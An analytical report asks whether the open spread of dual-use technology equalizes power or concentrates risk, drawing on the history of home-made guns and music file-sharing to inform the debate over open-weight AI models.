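# Does the open spread of a dual-use technology equalize power or concentrate risk? The record of home-made guns and file-sharing, and what it says about AI

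## What do "equalizing power" and "concentrating risk" mean?

A dual-use technology has both harmless and harmful uses, and its builders have to decide how widely to share it. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) that AI models anyone can download "move power from corporations to the public". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that one downloadable Chinese model gives malicious actors significantly more ability to attack computer systems, though it can also help defenders. They were writing for Anthropic, which sells access to its own closed models.

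Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holders to many users, could equalize power and concentrate risk at the same time. It could give nearly everyone something useful while giving a handful of people the means to do serious damage. Years of evidence are available on two older technologies that have already spread this widely, guns that people make with desktop machines and music and film that people copy from each other's computers. Like downloadable AI, both rely on a published digital file that people can copy freely and use to make or run something.

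### The three technologies

A 3D printer builds an object by laying down thin layers of material, usually plastic. A small computer-controlled mill cuts the shape out of a solid block. Both machines follow a digital file that contains much of the skill a machinist used to need. Most of what people make this way is harmless, such as brackets, toys and spare parts.

Modern firearms are modular, so an owner can swap components or assemble a whole gun from parts bought one at a time, according to *Promulgate a regulation to update the definition of "frame or receiver"* (2020), a memo from the gun-control group Giffords. US federal law regulates only one of those components, called the frame on a handgun and the receiver on a rifle. *Summary of Final Rule 2021R-05F*, from ATF, the federal agency that enforces gun law, describes it as the part that houses one specific piece of the firing mechanism.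 This part needs a serial number, and for legal purposes it is more or less the gun. A person who makes it at home and buys the rest can end up with a working firearm that has no serial number.

In this report, a home-made gun is a firearm that a private person makes, usually without a serial number. US agencies call it a "privately made firearm" and the press calls it a "ghost gun". Some home-made guns are built from kits of nearly finished parts without any 3D printing, so a count of home-made guns includes some that were not printed. A conversion device is a separate item, a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun, which fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, fire automatically.

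File-sharing means copying files directly between users' computers, often without the copyright holder's consent. A program on each computer offers some of the user's files to strangers and downloads files from theirs. Someone who shares a song still has it afterwards, so any loss falls on the artist or company that might otherwise have sold a copy.

An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a model's weights as the numbers it learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify; the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can modify it in unrestricted ways. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users send it requests. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses "open source" to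 mean that the training data and code are released as well as the weights, which few developers do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In the ranking that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models usually lag by about four months. So for AI, the question is mostly what happens when the public gets models nearly as capable as the best ones, slightly later.

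Model weights can also spread as songs did. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer can ask download sites to stop offering a model but cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can still share them from computer to computer.

### Ability, relative power and control

"Power" can mean at least three things in this dispute, and people slide between them.

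Ability is what a person can do. Gladstein's central example is a dissident who needs to plan a protest overnight and can run an AI model on her own laptop, where the authorities cannot read her questions. The model gives her an ability she did not have before, regardless of what anyone else has gained.

Relative power is what the dissident can do compared with others, above all the people she is up against. Gladstein himself says that authoritarian states, China in particular, are using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. Whether she is now better placed against the police depends on how much each of them gained.

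The spread of a technology can equalize power without concentrating risk, or the reverse. In a made-up example, ten small workshops and one large firm all write software, and then a capable model comes out that anyone can download.

| | Tasks a week before | Tasks a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten workshops | 2 | 6 |
| The large firm | 20 | 120 |
| Workshops' share of all tasks | 50% | 33% |

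Every workshop can do three times as much. But the firm owns more computers and has staff who know how to use the model, so its output rises sixfold, and the workshops together fall from half of all the work to a third. If they compete for the same customers, they may well be worse off despite having better tools. If the firm had only gone from 20 to 30, the workshops' share would have risen to two thirds. The same release can therefore raise or lower their share, depending on how much each side can add to it. CSET raises the same worry about real models, noting that many people who can download one lack the data and computing power to get much out of it.

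Control is how far someone can make other people do things, or stop them. In Kapoor and colleagues' account of AI, the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for everyone who uses it, whereas anyone who builds on an open model can change that. An open letter on open-weight models that Microsoft (2026) published makes a similar case for giving Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Strictly, this is freedom from someone else's control, not control over others. A song file gives its holder that freedom but no control over anyone, while a gun can give its holder a way to threaten people.

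Control can also move elsewhere without shrinking. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among businesses that build on them, but think the models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of a few suppliers in the markets for computing and specialized chips.

Each sense needs its own evidence. Ability is measured by what beginners manage to do and at what cost. Relative power requires figures for both sides, before and after the technology spreads. Control depends on who needs whose permission and who can refuse. Much of the case for equalizing power rests on evidence of ability. Gladstein, for example, describes activists who built apps for the families of jailed dissidents simply by talking to AI agents. That is good evidence of ability, but it does not by itself show that any government lost power relative to the activists.

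### Few offenders, few victims, few events

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people and the severity of that harm, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes from an international safety standard. Total risk does not measure how the harm is spread. Suppose a technology injures 100 people a year in a city of a million, an average risk of one in ten thousand. That average is the same whether a hundred people each injure one person or five people cause nearly all the injuries. It is also the same whether the victims come from all over the city or from the same dozen streets, and even if 90 of them were hurt on a single afternoon.

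People who say that open release hands dangerous abilities to the few who will misuse them usually have in mind harm with few offenders. Testing that claim requires records that tie each injury to a person, such as court cases, and an estimate of how many people have the technology and do nothing bad with it. Missing serial numbers make this harder because they remove one of the main ways of linking a gun to a buyer. Finding that offenders are a small minority isn't enough, because that is true of almost everything, including kitchen knives. A finding would matter for policy if it showed that a few people cause most of the harm and that somebody could identify or block them without taking the technology away from everyone else.

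When harm falls on a small part of the population, the victims may not be the people who benefited. The relevant data are the victims' age, sex and address, and how often the same people or places are harmed repeatedly, compared with the make-up of the whole population. For file-sharing, the equivalent would be lost income, broken down by artist and company.

Testing whether harm is concentrated in a few extreme events requires a long list of incidents and the size of each, from which one can calculate what share of the total harm came from the largest one percent. This is the hardest sense to test because the events that matter most may not have happened yet. If a disaster happens once every fifty years on average, a ten-year record has about an 80% chance of missing it, which would make the technology look safe.

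The literature on AI contains versions of more than one of these worries, sometimes in the same document. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They also warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, one unnoticed flaw can make them all fail together. The first prediction is about offenders, while the second is about events and requires no offender, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

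### What else a design needs, and what it adds

Anyone can copy a cake recipe posted online, but baking the cake still takes an oven, flour, eggs and some practice. These are complements, the things a person still needs to use a design, such as a machine, a part, a skill or computing power. Most are easy to get. But if one company made all the baking powder in the country, a rule on that company would affect every cake made with it. Baking powder would then be a chokepoint, meaning a complement or intermediary controlled by so few people or companies that a rule on them affects everyone.

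The three technologies differ in what a person needs besides the file. Playing a song takes little more than a computer. Making a gun takes a machine, material, patience and usually some factory-made metal parts. US law in effect made the frame or receiver a chokepoint, since licensed manufacturers had to put a serial number on it, but desktop machines let people make that part themselves. For AI, the requirements depend on the size of the model. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* notes that the Hugging Face website already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, so that there is "no single kill switch". But the largest models need hardware that few people own, and Gladstein concedes that the ones small enough for a phone are too weak to do what activists need.

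Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose the town had 50 kitchen fires in the year before the recipe appeared and 53 in the year after. If nothing else changed, the recipe's marginal risk is three fires, and the other 50 don't count against it. If two of the three new cooks would have found a similar recipe in the library, the marginal risk is one fire. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

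Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including older tools such as web search and closed models that do the same job under supervision, and the answer can change with the choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a case in which each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, so each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. A baseline can also rise gradually. If each new recipe site adds 2% to the previous year's fires, no single site looks worth a complaint, but after ten of them the town has 61 fires instead of 50.

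Findings about marginal risk also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models, and they rated the marginal risk there as low. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues had described an open model that could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic competes with that model's developer, which is a reason to look for other assessments, but the 2024 rating was based on much weaker models and can't be applied to newer ones.

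### Limits of the comparison

Two cases are a small sample. They are also famous because the files spread and the authorities struggled to control them, while a published design that nobody copied would have caused no dispute. So these cases probably make suppression look harder than it is on average.

The two cases also differ from each other. The alleged harm from file-sharing is lost money, which can't be added to gunshot wounds, so we can learn little about injury from its record. We can learn more about whether anyone can withdraw a file, and who ends up stronger when copying becomes free. The gun record does include injuries and deaths, but much of it comes from the United States, where factory-made guns are unusually easy to buy. A home-made gun should therefore add less risk there than in a country where factory-made guns are scarce.

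A home-made gun also works in one place at a time, in one person's hands, while someone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Neither guns nor songs could have produced a disaster on the scale some people fear from AI, so their records provide almost no evidence about harm concentrated in a few extreme events. For that kind of harm, the argument has to rely on evidence from AI itself and on the offense-defense balance, which is how much attackers gain from a technology relative to defenders.

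## Why would open diffusion equalize power, and why might it concentrate risk?

In October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers kept printing diagrams of protons and neutrons while hardly anyone asked how hard the bomb was to make. He thought the answer would decide who ruled whom. As a rough rule, he wrote, ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple.

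He reasons that a state controls its subjects partly because it can outfight them. If almost anyone can make or smuggle a weapon that can compete with the state's own, that advantage shrinks. The state then loses power over the individual, and large states lose power over small ones.

The flintlock musket was good enough to fight with and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and Orwell credits it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every advance favored the big industrial states. Five of them could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

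Orwell's claim is a generalization in a newspaper essay, and he allows for exceptions. He writes that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also writes that a bomb as cheap as an alarm clock might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have "plunged us back into barbarism". The best-known argument that cheap weapons equalize power therefore includes the worry about concentrated risk.

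### From rifles to files

Cody Wilson was a law student in Texas when he started Defense Distributed, which in May 2013 published plans for the Liberator, the first widely available 3D-printable pistol. Popular Science's *Q+A* with him, from the week after the Sandy Hook school shooting, summarized the project's view that technology would soon make gun regulation irrelevant, and that this was good. Reason described his aim in the headline *3D-Printed Guns Activist Sees Opportunity To Empower Individuals, Disempower the State*. According to Brown Political Review, he thought the technology would increase equality as well as freedom, because civilians would match the government's capacity for violence and self-defense.

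In steps, the argument is that a government which decides who may own a gun has power over everyone who has to ask. It exercises that power through the companies that make and sell guns. Anyone can copy a gun file without dealing with those companies, and nobody can call the copies back. So publishing the file takes away the government's power to decide. (The State Department soon demanded that Wilson take the files down, which led to years of litigation.)

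Most of this is about control, meaning whether people need someone's permission, and it would hold even if the printed pistol were a bad weapon. The claim that civilians would match the government's capacity for violence is much stronger. I don't think a plastic pistol brings them close to that, because police and armies have many ways to counter a handgun.

In AI, the equalizing argument is more about companies than governments. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The industry responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on July 24 and more than 200 companies and organizations signed.

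The signatories reason that many firms can build on a capable open model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. Those firms compete with each other and with the model developers, which lowers costs and spreads the gains more widely. A business that runs its own copy can also keep its data, adapt the model and avoid depending on a single supplier. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one hurts all its users at once. Their precedent is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

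Some advocates of open models admit that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union had already made a case closer to Orwell's. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), he argues that open research spreads expertise, which is among the scarcest things needed to build a leading model, and so makes it less likely that one company or nation will dominate. He gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights were open, the US search company Perplexity could train a version without the censorship. Stanley isn't sure how thorough such retraining can be, but only the developer can attempt it on a closed model.

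### Why a few users might matter more than all the rest

Terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin looks at much the same history as Orwell and is alarmed by it. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) separates closed periods of innovation from open ones. In closed periods, governments develop things like nuclear weapons and jet fighters in expensive, secret programs. In open periods, private people buy new technologies, tinker with them and combine them in ways the inventors didn't foresee. Her open periods include the late nineteenth century, with its radios, airplanes and high explosives, and the years since 1993, when the US government opened its information technologies to commercial development. One of her examples is hobbyists printing guns from online files.

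In *Power to the People* (2020), Cronin argues that open technologies reach everyone, including violent people, and give them means of killing that only states used to have. Violent groups don't necessarily pick the most advanced weapon. In her reply to a set of reviews (Law, Avant and colleagues 2021, *Roundtable XII-14*), Cronin points out that several other explosives never caught on as dynamite did, and that some better technologies failed to spread. The technologies that spread are cheap, easy to use, portable, useful for many purposes and symbolically powerful. The Kalashnikov rifle, which appears on the flag of Mozambique, is five to ten times as widespread as the next most common family of rifles. She cites an estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year, though that figure doesn't separate terrorists from soldiers.

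Deborah Avant, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, objects that almost all of these features also make a technology useful to harmless people. A good phone, for example, is cheap, portable and easy to use. She adds that states use new technology for violence too, and Cronin replies that her book set out to explain non-state groups. The first objection seems to me more serious. We may be able to use Cronin's list to predict which technologies will spread, but not whether the harm will outweigh the good. To predict that, we would need to know what share of users are violent and how much damage each of them can do.

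The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes this to the extreme. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, a battery and two sheets of glass. Keeping that secret would have failed sooner or later, since other people would have found it too, and no government could have collected all the glass. His argument is roughly:

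1. Some technology makes it easy for one person or a small group to do enormous damage.
2. The police can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop them in advance.
3. In any large and varied population, a few people would do it even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. So, if nothing else changes, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely.

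The more harm a technology can do, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if, in that year, the same team could make a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident such a technology doesn't exist. The economist Robin Hanson was more skeptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, because he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already under way, but a series showing no increase wouldn't rule out a sudden jump.

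Bostrom's remedies, far more preventive policing and stronger global governance, would give states a great deal of power over individuals, which is the kind of imbalance that worried Orwell. Another of Bostrom's scenarios involves only a few powerful states, each tempted to strike first, so keeping a weapon in few hands isn't automatically safe either.

### What Amodei concedes

Anthropic declined to sign the open letter, and Amodei, who runs the company, replied to it on July 27 (Amodei 2026). Axios reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its closed-model business.

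He concedes that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He opposes banning them. He argues that stopping US businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and he admits that it would shield US AI companies from competition.

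Unlike the signatories, Amodei doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, since a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release. His main worry, ahead of misuse, is that authoritarian governments will get stronger AI than the United States, and he says that danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights.

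Amodei explains his fear of misuse in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the people able to release a plague have mostly been the people least likely to want to, because they tend to have doctorates, careers and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. An AI model that can guide an ordinary person through the whole process would give a disturbed loner the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

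He thinks the best objection to this view is that the work might take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. A germ can also infect the person who releases it, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies many violent people have. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

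### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose each person who has some technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that one person doesn't misuse it is then 0.9999, and the chance that none of N people do is 0.9999^N. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore 1 − 0.9999^N.

| People with the technology | Average misuses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
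|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | near certainty |

Everyone in this example is equally likely to misuse the technology, so the risk rises from negligible to near certain only because more people have access. To bring the yearly chance of misuse back down to 1% with a million people, each person would have to be about 10,000 times less likely to misuse it, or 1 in 100 million.

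The formula assumes that the actors are independent, but some unknowns are the same for all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology can't do the harm, and a 50% chance that it can and the misuse rate is 2 in 10,000. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But with a million people, the chance of at least one misuse is only about 50%, because if the technology can't do the harm, it doesn't matter how many people try. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about this kind of shared unknown, which adding more users to the calculation doesn't resolve.

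People also copy each other. If misuses come in waves of ten, and 10,000 actors still produce one misuse a year on average, a wave comes about once every ten years. The chance of any misuse in a given year then falls from 63% to about 10%, but when misuse does happen, ten attacks come together. Bostrom expects worse. He thinks a first attack would make the idea familiar everywhere, which would add new attacks and raise the average.

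The other big simplification is that everyone has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse a year. If 1,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance instead, the average is one misuse in a thousand years. If a release then adds 100,000 amateurs at 1 in 10,000 each, the average jumps to ten a year, which is the kind of increase Amodei worries about. But if only one in a thousand of those amateurs has the patience and equipment to finish, the average drops to one misuse in a hundred years. We can therefore infer very little from the number of downloads until we know how many people can complete the job.

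And "at least one misuse" could mean a stolen password or an epidemic, which the formula counts alike.

The same calculation also supports the open letter's point about single points of failure, which favors openness. If ten hospitals depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing badly in a year, there is a 1% chance that all ten are affected at once. With ten separate models, each with the same 1% chance, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one hospital has a failure, but practically no chance that they all do. This benefit depends on the models being different, because ten hospitals running copies of the same open model would share its flaws.

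### The case for looking at complements

The first two arguments focus on what the design itself gives ordinary people or dangerous ones. A third view is that a design is useless without complementary resources, which some people have far more of than others. On this view, when the design becomes free, the advantage goes to whoever holds the resources that are still scarce.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a theory of this kind for weapons in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. His central claim, as quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, is that the spread of a military innovation depends mostly on how much money and organizational change it takes to adopt it. On this theory, a group that has the design for a weapon still needs the money and organization to make use of it.

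Horowitz's clearest case is the aircraft carrier. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which applies his theory to AI, recounts how the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to run carriers and failed. Similarly, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move forces quickly.

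New military methods do not always favor the richest or most established actors. Suicide bombing requires a lot of organizational change. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were old and had done well with other methods, never did. Britain's new dreadnought battleships made older ships obsolete, which helped Germany catch up because it had no large old fleet to replace. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else because they cost a great deal and required little reorganization.

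In 2018, Horowitz described two possible futures for AI. If commercial firms drove progress and computing became cheap, military uses would spread quickly and nobody would keep a lead for long. If only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford the computing, AI would help "the rich get richer". Parts of both have come true. Capable models now spread within months, but the hardware for the largest ones is still controlled by a few organizations.

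Both sides of the 2026 dispute seem to accept some of this in their policy proposals. The letter's signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, which would be unnecessary if the weights were enough. The signatories include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, which sell chips or computing and could gain customers when a good model is free. Amodei agrees with the signatories on very little about defense, but he also treats access to computing as important, and wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

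Wilson ran into the same problem before he had printed a gun. In 2012 the printer company Stratasys learned of his plans, canceled his lease on one of its printers and sent a team to take it back. He later made the Liberator on another Stratasys printer that he had bought on eBay. He needed the complement, a printer, but the company that made it couldn't keep him from getting one.

The weakness of this view is that it can explain any outcome after the fact, because with enough searching we could find some useful complement that the winner had. Horowitz sees a similar danger in arguments from culture, since it is hard to know whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. To test the view, someone has to name the scarce complement first and then check who gained.

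### What each view would lead us to expect

| What to look at | Diffusion equalizes power | Diffusion concentrates risk | Power follows the complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People with little power before, relative to the firms or states they face | A small number of people who can now do serious harm | Whoever has the machines, parts, money or staff |
| Companies and governments that controlled access | They lose income or control and don't get it back | They face new attackers, whatever happens to their income | They lose only if someone else holds the complements |
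| Harm as more people get the files | Small, or offset by better defense | Grows with the number of users, including unskilled ones | Follows the supply of parts and machines, not downloads |
| A rule on one complement while the files stay online | People find substitutes | It helps only if the complement is scarce | Use and harm both fall |

The most useful evidence comes from times when access to the files changes but access to complements, such as machines and parts, does not, or the reverse. If downloads rise tenfold while the supply of machines and parts stays flat, and harm rises too, that counts against the complements view. If a government restricts a part while the files stay online, and harm drops and stays down, that counts against Wilson. If harm drops for only a few months, until people find another part, that counts in his favor.

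We can use income to distinguish the equalizing view from the complements view if we compare shares, as with the ten workshops, and not just earnings.

The best early sign of catastrophic risk is probably the skill of the people behind smaller attacks. If Amodei is right, court records should start to show people with no training pulling off attacks that used to take a specialist. If complements such as money, equipment and staff matter more, the successful attackers should still be mostly groups that have them.

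## Did file-sharing take power from the record and film companies, and what did enforcement change?

Napster, launched in 1999, was the first file-sharing program to reach millions of people. Until then, record companies had controlled copying largely because making and selling discs took factories, trucks and shops. Napster users needed only a computer and an internet connection to copy a song, so the companies almost immediately lost control over who had a copy. It took much longer to learn how much income they lost and whether courts could restore any of their control.

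### Three ways to find a song

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes how Napster worked. A user put songs in a folder, and Napster's program sent the file names, but not the songs, to the company's servers. When someone searched for a title, a server checked the names of all the files available at that moment and sent back a list. It then gave the searcher the internet address of a computer that had the song, and the song went directly from that computer to the searcher's.

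Every search therefore passed through one company, Napster, and the record companies sued it. The trial court found that as many as 87% of the files on Napster might be under copyright. The University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* explains that the appeals court reasoned that Napster knew of specific infringing files, could block the people offering them, and didn't. Knowing only that some users might infringe would not have been enough to make it liable. The free service closed in 2001.

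Napster's rivals had no central index. Grokster's program turned some users' computers into "supernodes", which kept temporary lists of the files on nearby machines and passed searches to each other. Some versions of the network behind StreamCast's Morpheus had no supernodes, and each computer forwarded searches to the computers connected to it. Neither company could see what anyone searched for or copied. The Ninth Circuit accepted in 2004 that this put them outside the Napster rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it was the first time a court had shielded file-sharing companies in a music piracy case.

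The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2005. Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, rested on the companies' conduct, not on their decentralized design. They had courted Napster's users, made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as copying increased. In an internal email, StreamCast discussed being ready to "capture the flood" of 32 million Napster users if a court closed Napster down. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. The law professor Goldman, in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, read this as a deliberately narrow decision, since few companies would ever again be able to advertise to a large group of infringers who had lost their service.

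BitTorrent was already spreading in 2003, so it cannot have been a response to that ruling, but it suited the ruling. The software cuts a file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file passes on the pieces they already have, so a popular file downloads faster as more people want it. The people sharing a file at a given moment are its "swarm". The software comes with no catalog of songs. Users find what they want on separate websites, of which The Pirate Bay became the best known, and those sites hold only small files that tell the software where to find the swarm. A programmer could therefore give BitTorrent away without mentioning music and leave the infringement to others.

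| System | What a search depends on | Whom the copyright owners could pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company's own servers | Napster |
| Grokster and Morpheus | Users' computers | The companies, given proof that they encouraged infringement |
| BitTorrent | Websites that other people run | The site operators, or the internet providers that connect users to them |

So each lawsuit shut down a company, but people could still copy files. In the complements view's terms, the index was a chokepoint in 2000 but no longer one by about 2003.

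### Two very different estimates of the loss

*How much of the decline in sound recording sales* (Liebowitz, 2014) reports that US music sales fell 54% in units and 70% in inflation-adjusted revenue between 1999 and 2013. The decline began when file-sharing did. But people were also spending more on DVDs, video games and cell phones in those years, and many had finished replacing their old records and cassettes with CDs.

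Comparing albums doesn't show how downloads affect sales either, because a hit gets more downloads and more sales than a flop. Downloads would appear to increase sales even if every one of them lost the label a customer.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, found a way around this. They had the logs of two servers on OpenNap, a successor to Napster, for 17 weeks in late 2002. The logs recorded 1.75 million downloads, about 0.01% of the world total, and the economists matched the American ones to weekly US sales of 680 albums. They then looked at German school holidays. Americans got many of their files from Germans, so they should have been able to download more when German students were at home sharing files. German school holidays have no other obvious effect on US album sales, so if sales dropped during them, downloading would be the likely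 cause.

They found no statistically significant drop in album sales. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002, 3% of that year's sales and less than a third of that year's decline of 80 million. They also checked summer sales. File-sharing fell by about 12% every summer, when US students left their fast campus connections, so if it hurt sales, summer's share of them should have grown after Napster. The share of albums sold between May and September barely changed, from 37.0% before Napster to 37.2% after.

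The summer test is weaker than it looks because it could easily miss a large effect. If file-sharing had cut album sales by 20%, a 12% drop in file-sharing over the summer would, on a rough calculation, raise the summer share of sales only from 37.0% to 37.7%. That share had already varied between 36.4% and 37.8% in the four years before Napster.

Most other researchers did find losses. Few could observe downloads, so most relied on surveys or on stand-ins such as how many people in a city or country had internet access. Liebowitz collected twelve studies that found harm and converted their results to one measure, the share of the sales decline that file-sharing explains. For example, if a study finds that file-sharing cut US sales by 20% in 2002, when unit sales were 22.5% below their 1999 level, file-sharing explains 20/22.5, or 89%, of the decline. A reader who mistakes the 20% for a share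 of the decline will think other causes explain four-fifths of it. Liebowitz accuses Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf of confusing the two measures in a later review of the literature.

On his scale, seven of the twelve studies attribute the whole decline to file-sharing, and an eighth does so in one of its two estimates. The average is slightly above 100%, which is possible because sales might otherwise have grown. If a shop's sales fell from 10 CDs to 8 but would have risen to 12 without file-sharing, the visible decline is 2 but the loss to file-sharing is 4, or 200% of the decline.

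An average of studies picked because they found harm will be too high. When Liebowitz added the two published studies that found none, the average fell to 89%. Two of the twelve studies are his own. The stand-ins for file-sharing can also exaggerate its effect, since people with internet access may buy fewer CDs because they are doing other things online. Hong, who is also on Liebowitz's list, first estimated an effect equal to the whole decline. After allowing for differences between the households online in 1999 and those that joined later, he got between 20% and 40%.

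Liebowitz's case against relying on the German holidays is stronger. In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (Liebowitz, 2016), he calculates that the holidays affected less than 0.2% of the files available to Americans, far too few to shift American downloading. He also points out that the published average implies that 79% of German students were on holiday in a typical week, about four times the true figure. He adds that the download data were never made public.

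In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) replied that Liebowitz had undercounted the German students who shared music. They wrote that files did arrive faster during the holidays, and that leaving out December or using other sources of variation, such as whether a band was touring Germany, made little difference to the result. They did not explain the 79%. In *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, Liebowitz (2017) compared their chart with the school calendar and found the two out of step by a week. If he is right, they compared American downloads in one week with German holidays in the week before, and almost all their main results are in doubt.

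By 2016 Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf argued that file-sharing had contributed to the decline but was not its main cause. They pointed to earlier slumps, such as the one after disco, when inflation-adjusted US revenue fell by 35%. The fall to 2013 was twice as deep, so an ordinary slump probably can't explain all of it. File-sharing probably caused a large part of the losses up to 2005, though any estimate from a third to all of them would be defensible. Its share of the losses after 2005 is less clear, because customers were also moving from albums to single songs. The two studies on Liebowitz's list that use later data attribute about 70% of the decline to file-sharing.

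The literature review in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reports that home video sales fell by 27% in the four years after BitTorrent arrived. Most of the studies it cites find that piracy displaced some sales, with exceptions including French cinema tickets and older films already showing on television.

### Did musicians stop making good music?

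The usual argument for copyright is that people will make less music, or worse music, if they can't earn income from it. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, tested this by trying to measure the quality of each year's new music. One of his three indexes combined 88 critics' lists, such as "best of the decade", covering more than 16,000 works released between 1960 and 2007. The other two used radio play and sales awards. Songs get less airplay as they age, so he counted a year as good if its songs got more airplay than their age would predict.

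The critics' index fell in the late 1990s and was stable after 2000, while the indexes based on airplay and sales rose substantially after 1999. NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), a summary of the work, also reports that independent labels accounted for a growing share of successful albums.

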